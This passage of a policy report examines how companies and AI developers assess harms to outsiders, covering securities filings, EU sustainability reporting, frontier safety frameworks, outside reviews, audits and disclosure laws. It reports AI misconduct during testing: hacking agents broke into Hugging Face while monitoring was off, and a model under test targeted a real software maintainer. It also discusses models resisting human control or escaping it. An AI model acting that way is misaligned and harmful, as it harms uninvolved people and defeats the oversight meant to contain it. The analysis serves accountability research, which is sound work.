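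The record is also incomplete where harm to outsiders is probably common. SEC filings cover only registered companies, and Saeri and colleagues sampled only listed ones, which excludes several leading developers. One of them, OpenAI, was linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. Malicious use makes up 43% of the incidents Allmendinger and colleagues collected but only 8% of those they could match with filings, mostly because the company whose software the culprit used was unnamed or did not file with the SEC.

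### European sustainability reports

If companies leave out harms to the public because investors don't need to know about them, the obvious remedy is to require double materiality. The EU has tried this on a large scale with its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, under which a company goes through ten topics, including climate change, pollution, its own workforce, workers in its supply chain, consumers and "affected communities". For each topic, it must assess both how its business affects people or the environment and what risks or opportunities the topic creates for the company itself. It must report on any topic where it finds a material effect, risk or opportunity.

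The standards also require companies to assess their effects before taking safeguards into account. A company with a serious pollution problem and an excellent filter should therefore report both. This rule forbids the step by which environmental assessors reduced 447 significant impacts to 22, though some companies may not have followed it in the first year.

*Double Materiality in Practice* (Nahrstedt, 2026) covers 241 large listed EU companies. In their reports for 2024, all but one considered their own workforce material. The share was 71% for workers in the supply chain, 70.5% for consumers, and 37.9% for affected communities, the lowest of all ten topics.

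These shares fall with distance from the company, which would fit with companies paying less attention to outsiders. Allmendinger and colleagues see a parallel with their own results. But companies could also simply affect outsiders less often. Every company in the sample had more than 500 employees whom it could affect, but not every company has a mine or a power station near a village. Differences between industries support this explanation. Communities were material for 82% of utilities, which build dams and power lines, and for 22% of information technology companies (five of 23). Nahrstedt recorded only whether a topic was material, and a company could qualify by reporting that it benefited communities, so the 37.9% may include companies that admitted no harm.

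For AI, the reporting topics may be a bigger problem than the companies' honesty, since none of the ten specifically covers AI. Technology companies seem to take "affected communities" to mean people living near their sites, and few of these companies have sites that disturb anyone, apart from data centres. A grandmother who loses her savings to a scam that uses a cloned voice is not the voice-cloning company's employee or customer, and she may live on another continent. Her loss could count as a serious impact under double materiality and still have no obvious place in the company's report.

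The second year's reports give little sign that companies were dropping harms to outsiders first. Among the 202 companies that Nahrstedt could follow into 2025, the share reporting on communities rose by half a percentage point. Fewer of them reported negative effects on communities, and the share of industrial companies doing so fell by 10.6 points. Across all topics, however, companies cut back more on reporting financial risks and opportunities than on reporting harm to people and the environment. Nahrstedt suggests that harm is harder to argue away once a company has identified it. The cuts could also reflect experience, imitation of other companies, or the expectation that the rules would soon weaken.

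Omnibus I, an amending law that took effect in March 2026, weakened the rules by limiting the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and annual turnover above €450 million, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026). Nahrstedt says about 80% of companies have escaped the duty. The law also removed sector-specific standards, which could have covered software, and gave companies wider rights to withhold information, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*.

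The reports that remain will be shorter, because revised standards cut the compulsory disclosures by more than 60% (XBRL, *Revised ESRS become law*). The standards came into force on 10 November 2026 and apply to financial years from January 2027, although companies can use them a year early. Companies still have to assess both kinds of materiality (EY, *European Commission adopts revised ESRS for sustainability reporting*).

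Most large AI companies, including American ones, are big enough that the EU's sustainability reporting rules will still cover them. The European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* explains that the reporting duty will extend to non-EU companies with more than €450 million of turnover in the EU. Allmendinger and colleagues propose matching European sustainability reports with the same AI incidents that they matched with SEC filings. Alphabet had to tell investors about the harm to the Turkish news sites only if it threatened their money. Researchers could see whether harms like that one appear once a company must also report its effects on other people.

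## How do developers of the most advanced AI judge risks that everyone would bear?

Securities filings seldom mention harm to society at large, but the developers of the most capable AI models also publish safety frameworks that are mainly about such harm. A framework explains how the developer will recognise that a model could help cause mass harm, and what it will do then. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counted thirteen organisations with such a framework. Much of the harm the frameworks cover would fall on outsiders. If somebody used a model to help engineer a pandemic, for example, most of the victims would never have used that model. The frameworks therefore seem at first to be a counterexample to the charge that organisations neglect outsiders when they assess their own risks.

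### How the frameworks work

Developers of advanced AI have no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate likelihood, so they rely less on scores than the tenant-screening company did. They pick a few possible catastrophes, work out which abilities in a model would make each one much more likely, and test new models for those abilities. A model that reaches the threshold for one of these abilities needs stronger safeguards.

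The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has four thresholds. One is whether a model could help people with a basic science education make known chemical or biological weapons. Another is whether it could replace the few hundred leading specialists who are currently needed to develop new ones. A third concerns AI systems that people rely on so heavily that sabotage by the systems themselves could make a later global catastrophe much more likely. The last concerns AI that automates research, including AI research, because faster progress could bring on the other dangers very quickly.

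OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first model the company had rated Critical. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without a person guiding each step. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

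The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, which means using a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. It also covers models that might resist human control.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | July 2026 | April 2025 | September 2025 |
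| Who accepts the remaining risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group; a board committee can overrule it | An internal governance body |
| What the public sees | A risk report every three to six months, with redactions | Test results and safeguards for major models | Test results for major models |

On all three lists, severity means harm to the world. An enterprise assessor might instead score a pandemic by what the developer would pay in damages. Anthropic describes its aim as making benefits exceed costs "from the perspective of the world at large".

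However, people within the developer decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) make the decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. The same two people also have to explain whether the benefits justify the risk, though an unusually large share of those benefits would go to the developer.

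Some of what they publish is surprisingly frank. Environmental assessors tended to assume that safeguards would work, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a section arguing only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model turned out to have hidden, pervasive bad aims. (The same chapter includes a review of the assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own AI.)

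### Which harms don't qualify

A threshold of thousands of deaths excludes nearly everything in the incident databases. Probably none of the 499 generative AI incidents that Li and colleagues coded would meet it, and the fraud against the grandmother certainly wouldn't. This is reasonable in a document about catastrophes, provided the developer deals with smaller harms elsewhere. For these, Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. But a usage policy only prohibits customers from using a model in certain ways, and a model can put people out of work without any customer breaking a rule.

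None of the three frameworks has a threshold for job loss, and size alone doesn't explain why. If AI put five million people out of work for a year, at $50,000 each, they would lose $250 billion, which would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm if lost wages count as economic damage. But The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is also plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Unemployment that builds up over several years, while interest rates and trade policy are also changing, could easily fail on measurability and speed. Slow harms are missing from the incident databases for much the same reason.

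Anthropic's policy partly covers concentration of power. Its threshold for automated research mentions rapid disruption of the global balance of power, and the company recommends controls strong enough to stop even a developer's chief executive from misusing a model to cause a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues found that none of the 100 largest listed companies had acknowledged this much. But Anthropic recommends these controls for the whole industry and says it can't commit to following them alone. The policy also has no threshold for a developer that becomes extremely powerful by lawfully selling a very good product.

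OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked the risk that its models could damage public information through persuasion. Its Critical level was for a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. The 2025 version dropped persuasion, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm and that other policies could deal with it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He accepted that society has to do part of the work of resisting manipulation, but thought OpenAI should still track the risk.

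OpenAI left manipulation out of the framework it designed for itself. A year later, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. This second framework covers "harmful manipulation", a harm to outsiders that the EU's code of practice names as a risk that developers must assess.

Developers also disagree about which dangers are catastrophic. OpenAI gave its first Critical rating in the cyberattack category, yet Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of the core threats in its August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz understands the argument that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough, but still finds the omission odd. A cyberattack that shuts down a hospital's computers does the same harm whichever company's model the attacker used.

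### When a competitor is more dangerous

Several frameworks also let a developer protect outsiders less because another developer already protects them badly. The argument depends on marginal risk, which is how much a model increases risk over some baseline. Comparing a new model with a world without AI is common and sensible, but Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) also referred, explicitly or implicitly, to a baseline that includes their competitors' models.

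OpenAI's clause, the most explicit, lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's clause lets it relax security against theft for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security.

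Anthropic had a clause like OpenAI's until February 2026, when it changed the whole policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take regardless of its competitors from those it recommends for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to take alone. It reasons that if careful developers paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace. The July policy describes this situation as likely but not yet real. If an argument about marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to delay development as needed if it has a clear lead in highly capable AI and can't make a strong case that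 catastrophic risk is contained.

The reasoning works best for deliberate misuse. Suppose companies A and B have equally capable models, but B's safeguards are weak. Ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon with AI, and each has a 1% chance of success with B's model and a 0.1% chance with A's. If all ten know about B's model and can easily switch to it, the expected number of successes is 10 × 1%, or 0.1 a year, with or without the safeguards A pays for.

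But if four of the groups stay with A's model because they don't know that B's is laxer, the expected number is 6 × 1% + 4 × 0.1%, or 0.064. When A copies B, it rises to 0.1, an increase of more than half. The argument therefore holds only if bad actors know which model is riskiest and can easily switch to it, and Williams and colleagues question both conditions. It also requires that two lax models together be no more useful to an attacker than one, which they consider unlikely because models have different strengths.

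Accidents work differently, because victims don't seek out the most dangerous model. Williams and colleagues give the examples of bad health advice and chatbots that assist suicide attempts, where harm grows with the number of people using a poorly protected model. Accidental harm to outsiders grows with use in the same way. Suppose A and B each sell AI agents, systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves. Each company's agents perform 100 million tasks a year. An agent damages an outsider's data in 0.5 of every million tasks with strict safeguards, and in two of every million with weak ones.

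| A's safeguards | Share of A's business that moves to B | Accidents at A | Accidents at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | None | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| As weak as B's | None | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Strict | Half | 25 | 300 | 325 |
| In between (1 per million) | None | 100 | 200 | 300 |

When A copies B, accidents rise from 250 to 400, although A's product is no worse than one already on the market. The bottom two rows show the best case for a clause like OpenAI's. If strict safeguards drive half of A's customers to B, there are 325 accidents, but if A partly relaxes its safeguards and keeps all its customers, there are 300. Partial relaxation therefore protects outsiders if strict safeguards would drive away more than a third of A's business. A would have to estimate that share itself, and it would profit from a high estimate.

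The clause is weakest for the danger that AI escapes human control. As Williams and colleagues point out, if one model carries a 1% chance of this, adding a second such model roughly doubles the overall chance. (If the two chances are independent, the total is 1.99%.) Escaped models might also make each other more dangerous.

A developer would struggle to know whether it was entitled to use such a clause. It can't see all of its competitor's safeguards, and may have trouble judging even its own model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it hadn't determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for stronger protection, so it applied the protection as a precaution. Williams and colleagues add that bias may lead companies to overrate their own safeguards and underrate those of others. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading its regulator to accept lower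 standards because a competitor had caused more deaths.

Even if each developer judges its own risk accurately, their decisions could together create a much larger risk. If ten developers each have a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 1%. If each then relaxed a safeguard and doubled its own chance to 0.2%, it could truthfully report that it had added only a tenth of a percentage point, but the total would rise to about 2%. This is the problem of cumulative impact again, with no single developer responsible for the total. The GovAI brief analyses what could happen, and doesn't document a case in which a developer lowered its safeguards this way.

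### What outside reviewers found

In 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded developers' frameworks against risk management in older safety-critical industries. Anthropic did best with 35%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, while Google DeepMind got 20%. These grades are now mainly of historical interest, because they measured only written commitments and Anthropic has replaced the framework that SaferAI graded. Reviewers have since examined whether a developer's risk assessments are correct.

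METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this. The next dispute was over Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which is crossed if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate and AI's own contribution is plausibly the cause. In its August report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

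According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. It thought the August report had understated the acceleration.

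According to Brinsa, METR's main analysis put progress after October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. So Anthropic's public sentence may even have been true. But someone who read "not yet by a factor of 2" could have assumed a factor of 1.3 and would not have known how close to 2 the company thought it was.

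Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers it, and some of the company's promises about competitors start to apply. This gives Anthropic a reason to report a figure just below two. It also revised the definition of the threshold in April and July 2026, explaining that the idea had been hard to define precisely. But Anthropic gave METR internal measurements and interviews with its researchers, which a company determined to hide the figure would be unlikely to do.

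Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra 2026). Four days later, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) notes that, in a document dated the day before, the company had said its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, since the document is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is heading.

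Outsiders can't check most of this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That would be bad for Anthropic's business, and also for the public if faster progress is dangerous, so the redactions don't show which concern mattered more. The terms of review have at least improved. For an October review of the chapter on misaligned models in Anthropic's risk report, Anthropic could veto publication, though *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that it removed nothing. For the November reviews, METR could disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. OpenAI also began admitting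 outside assessors that month, as its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes.

METR's finding is about accuracy, and only indirectly about outsiders. METR didn't compare Anthropic's estimates of danger to the public with its estimates of danger to the company, such as the chance of losing a large customer. Showing that Anthropic gives outsiders less weight would require that comparison, and a finding that it underestimated danger to the public more often.

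### Harm during testing

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's decision to run the test. METR investigated in August and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any advance assessment of what the test could do to other companies. Its framework gave it little reason to write one. The framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. At the High level, it requires them before release, and this model was unreleased. The incident would also have fallen outside the framework's definition of severe harm, which sets the threshold for financial damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Even the complete destruction of Hugging Face would have cost a small fraction of that.

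Monitoring that might have caught the agents wasn't running. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The difficulty is partly circular, because OpenAI runs tests like this one to find out how dangerous a model is, but it chose the precautions for this test based on how dangerous it already thought the model was. An assessor concerned about outsiders would have assumed the worst until the results came in.

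As a precaution, OpenAI has since paused training for about two weeks, put its largest training run on hold, and made continuous monitoring compulsory for training its most capable models. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed. A cost of that size may explain why a company would be slow to adopt such a safeguard voluntarily when most of the benefit goes to others.

On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. If the state wins, companies will bear more of the cost of such incidents when they cause them. Because the state alleges that the attack was foreseeable, companies also have a reason not to put warnings about such attacks in writing.

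Such failures also occur without a profit motive. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body with no product to launch, and it exists to protect the public from dangerous AI. That same July, it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and safeguards against hacking off, and the model targeted a real software project and its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. When the institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often. Whatever assessment the institute had made beforehand did not stop the model from targeting a stranger. Both testers seem to have paid more attention to measuring what a model could do than to the people it might reach.

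### What the law leaves to developers

Legislators in California, New York and the EU built on the developers' voluntary frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. They must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, which matters for incidents like the one at Hugging Face. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident, of certain kinds, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. That threshold is much lower than OpenAI's, which is thousands of deaths, but the single-incident requirement excludes job loss and a gradual decline in the quality of public information.

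SB 53 leaves the most important judgements to the developer, which sets its own capability thresholds, chooses its safeguards and decides how much risk is acceptable. The law gives companies a reason to promise less, because a developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking an ambitious promise but may be complying if it publishes a weak framework and follows it.

New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have let a court reject a developer's own judgement of the risk. The amended law instead follows California's approach, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

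Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act. Signatories must assess four risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and look for others, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. A developer could therefore have to assess effects on jobs or public information if it judged them serious enough to qualify. The developer also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it must not go ahead with a model that fails them.

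Under the code, developers may compare their model with openly available ones when deciding how well to protect it from theft. Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether developers may make the same comparison for other safeguards, such as those that stop a model from helping someone make a weapon. Neither the code nor the two American laws appear to oblige a developer to ask, or even warn, the outsiders whose computers its agents might reach during a test.

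## What makes organisations count harms to outsiders?

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, so the auditors had much the same conflict of interest as a consultant who writes a mining company's impact statement. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to remove most of that conflict for half of the factories. Their experiment, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), is the most thorough test of any remedy for biased assessment.

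### The Gujarat experiment

Under the old system, many auditors can't have been taking all the samples they reported. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000. This happened even though the rules seemed strict. An auditor could lose its licence for a false report, and could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

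The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. In the treatment group of 233 plants, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random and paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors.

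Near the end of the second year, the engineering colleges also repeated readings at some of those 240 plants. They found that 29% of the auditors' readings showed a pollutant within the legal limit when it was above it. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would look plausible. In the treatment group, they were 23 percentage points less common, a drop of about 80%.

Some audit firms worked in both groups during the same year and reported higher pollution at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

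About six months after the last audits, average pollution from plants in the treatment group was 0.21 standard deviations lower than from the other plants (the standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant or cutting off its electricity, for those far above the limit. Where regulators ignore bad results, the same reform might have made reports honest without reducing pollution.

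The treatment plants got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues expected the changes to depend on one another. An independent auditor who was paid too little would still skip samples, and one who wanted the factory's business next year would still have a reason to be lenient, even with occasional spot checks. The researchers have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself.

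The reform corrected harm scores that were too low. It did not test a remedy for leaving harms out entirely, because the auditors worked from a fixed list of pollutants. It also relied on measurements that a second team could repeat. The same approach could reasonably be tried on the tenant-screening company's error rate, since a second team could trace a sample of rejected applicants, but not on the damage that fabricated videos do to public trust, which nobody could measure in a repeatable way.

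The new fee was almost double the old one, but the extra expense was modest, at 21,000 rupees (about $420) per audit. The old fee was low partly because the auditors weren't doing the work.

### Audits of hiring software in New York

New York City has required audits of some AI systems since July 2023 under Local Law 144, which its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may not use such a tool unless it has had a bias audit in the past year and information about the audit is public. Most of the people the audit is meant to protect are job applicants, who have no say in which software an employer uses.

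The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women go through to the next round, the women's rate is 0.8 times the men's. American regulators usually treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) studied all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In *Auditing the Audits*, they point out that applicants often don't state their sex or ethnicity. Suppose another 40 people had applied without stating their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected. The women's rate would then be 40 out of 140, and the ratio would fall to 0.57. Gerchick and colleagues found that the ratios for many of the audited tools could fall below 0.8 once they allowed for missing data.

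Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence. Employers decide for themselves whether they do any of these, so two with identical software can reach opposite answers. The students therefore couldn't tell which of the other 373 employers were breaking the law.

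*Null Compliance* found that almost all of the published impact ratios were above 0.8. The tools may be fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them. Local Law 144 was meant to stop employers from leaving harms out of their assessments. It sets no minimum ratio, so it doesn't stop an employer from publishing a ratio of 0.5 and continuing to use the tool, but other discrimination laws still apply to employers who measure a harm and disregard it.

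Those other laws also give employers a reason not to know their own results. The maximum penalty for ignoring Local Law 144 is $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 a year for a single violation. Suppose an employer thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of paying that, which is an expected cost of $54,750. Suppose also that publishing a bad ratio would raise the chance of a lawsuit on the scale of SafeRent's $2.275 million settlement by five percentage points, which adds an expected cost of $113,750. On these invented odds, ignoring the law is cheaper than publishing the ratio. This is the objection that compulsory audits reduce candour. Higher fines answer only part of it, because an employer that fears lawsuits can also avoid the audit by giving the software slightly less weight in its decisions.

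Enforcement has been weak too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the New York State Comptroller's review of the law's first two years. DCWP relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached it. DCWP also examined 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

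DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. By November 2026 it had more money and staff, a new analytics division and a commissioner with a reputation for aggressive enforcement, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). These changes may lead more employers to publish bias audits, but the law still doesn't set a pass mark.

### Audits of the most advanced AI

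*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more demanding system for developers of the most capable models. Auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses unreleased models internally, and check its safety claims against information the public can't see.

The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors have more access and take less on trust. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

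| | Gujarat experiment | New York's hiring law | Frontier auditing proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | The employer | Open, but with standard terms to prevent shopping for a lenient auditor |
| Who pays | A central pool | The employer | Open; alternatives to payment by the developer need urgent study |
| Who checks the auditor | Engineering colleges | DCWP, which has reviewed some published audits | A new "auditor of auditors" |
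| Who acts on a bad result | The pollution regulator | Nobody, under this law | The company's board and, in some cases, regulators |

Auditors without access to internal information can do little more than check paperwork. New York employers mostly lease their software, and *Null Compliance* notes that neither they nor their auditors can usually see the vendor's training data or the model's inner workings. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and to see information such as model internals, decision records and how computing power is allocated. With this kind of access, METR could see that Anthropic was closer to its threshold for automated research than the company's public report suggested.

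Giving auditors access to information doesn't prevent box-ticking. The auditors of Europe's large platforms had legal rights to information, but most still concentrated on whether the platform had documented a process. Brundage and colleagues see the same danger, and would let auditors choose their own tests instead of confirming the ones the company picked. They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the system changes.

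An audit can also harm outsiders by delaying a useful product. Suppose that software for reading hospital scans would prevent £12 million of harm to patients a year, but might have a hidden fault that would cause them £40 million of harm. A three-month audit that was certain to find the fault would delay £3 million of benefits. If the chance of a fault is 10%, the audit prevents £4 million of expected harm and is worth the delay. At 5%, it prevents only £2 million, and patients would be better off without it. This is a good argument for starting audits during development and concentrating on dangerous systems. It is weaker when only the developer makes it, because the developer profits from launching early and may be the only one who knows enough to estimate the chance of a fault.

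### When companies have to publish a number

Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, mining companies that report to the SEC have had to include safety violations and injuries in their financial reports, although the same records were already on a government website. Citations for safety violations then fell by about 11% and injuries by 13% compared with mines whose owners did not have to report, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, which describes research by Hans Christensen and three colleagues. Productivity fell by 0.9%.

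Investors seem to have provided the pressure. When a company reported an imminent-danger order directly to them, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the government website. Mine managers presumably already knew about the injuries, so the reporting rule must have worked by making it more expensive to disregard them, not by bringing them to managers' attention.

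Miners are employees, and their injuries cost their employer money, so carbon dioxide is a better test of whether disclosure helps outsiders. It harms people all over the world, most of whom have nothing to do with the company emitting it. Since 2013, UK-incorporated companies listed on a major stock exchange have had to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared these companies' European sites with those of listed companies from other EU countries. The UK companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in gross margins. Here too, the figures for individual sites were already public.

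In *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, Jouvenot and Krueger (2019) estimate the effect of the same rule at about 16%. Downar and colleagues point out that this estimate uses figures that companies volunteered or that private data firms estimated. Downar and colleagues use verified site records, so their lower estimate is probably safer.

Companies can also move harm to places where they don't have to report it. A US programme required power plants that emit more than 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year to publish their emissions in a standard form. Emission rates at those plants fell by 7%. But companies that also owned smaller, exempt plants appear to have shifted production to them, and emission rates there rose by 25–56% (NBER's *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021)). Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues found that companies in the programme improved their carbon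 intensity more than others did, but not their total emissions. An AI company that had to report only on its largest models could likewise move work to smaller ones.

All of these rules required a number that readers could compare between companies and years. Securities filings mostly describe AI risks in general terms, so investors can't tell whether one company harms more people than another. Requiring developers to report the electricity used to train and run each model might work much as the carbon rule did. Developers have almost stopped volunteering such figures. It is harder to think of a number for damage to public debate.

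Publicity can also lead companies to reduce a harm without any law, if outsiders can measure it. In 2018 a study called *Gender Shades* tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, and named the companies whose products did badly on women with darker skin. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test later in 2018. The three named companies, IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, had all released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

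The comparison involves only five companies, and the ones named were not chosen at random, so it is suggestive at best. The named companies also knew which test they had failed, so they may have improved more on that test than in ordinary use. But the original study had found a harm that the companies' own published accuracy figures did not show, which makes it one of the few remedies here that addressed the omission of harms.

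### Fines, damages and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for more of the losses it causes outsiders. American factories polluted more after a court ruling protected their parent companies from clean-up costs, so making parent companies liable for those costs should lead factories to pollute less. How much would the law have to change to affect the tenant-screening company?

The company's extra check costs $300,000 a year and cuts the chance of a serious fault by one percentage point, so the company will buy it only if a fault would cost it at least $30 million. It currently expects a fault to cost it $9.5 million. A regulator that detected one fault in four would have to fine the company $82 million to make up the difference. The company has assets of only $20 million, so it couldn't pay, and a larger fine wouldn't change its decision.

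A fine for skipping the check would work better. Skipping it saves the company $205,000 a year ($300,000 less the $95,000 the check is worth to it). If inspectors have a one-in-four chance of noticing, any fine above $820,000 makes it cheaper to buy the check, and the company can afford a fine of that size. But the regulator has to know which precautions are worth requiring. It would also punish companies that have harmed nobody yet, and a company facing such a rule may buy only the check on the regulator's list.

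Compulsory insurance is another way to deal with companies that can't pay. If the screening company were liable for the full $45 million and had to insure against it, a fair premium would be $900,000 a year (2% of $45 million) without the check and $450,000 with it. Spending $300,000 on the check would cut its premium by $450,000. The premium also puts the expected cost of a distant lawsuit into this year's budget, where a manager is more likely to notice it. But the insurer has to be able to tell whether the company runs the check. Insurance also can't create liability that the law doesn't impose. If the company were liable for only a tenth of the tenants' losses, the check would save it $45,000 in premiums.

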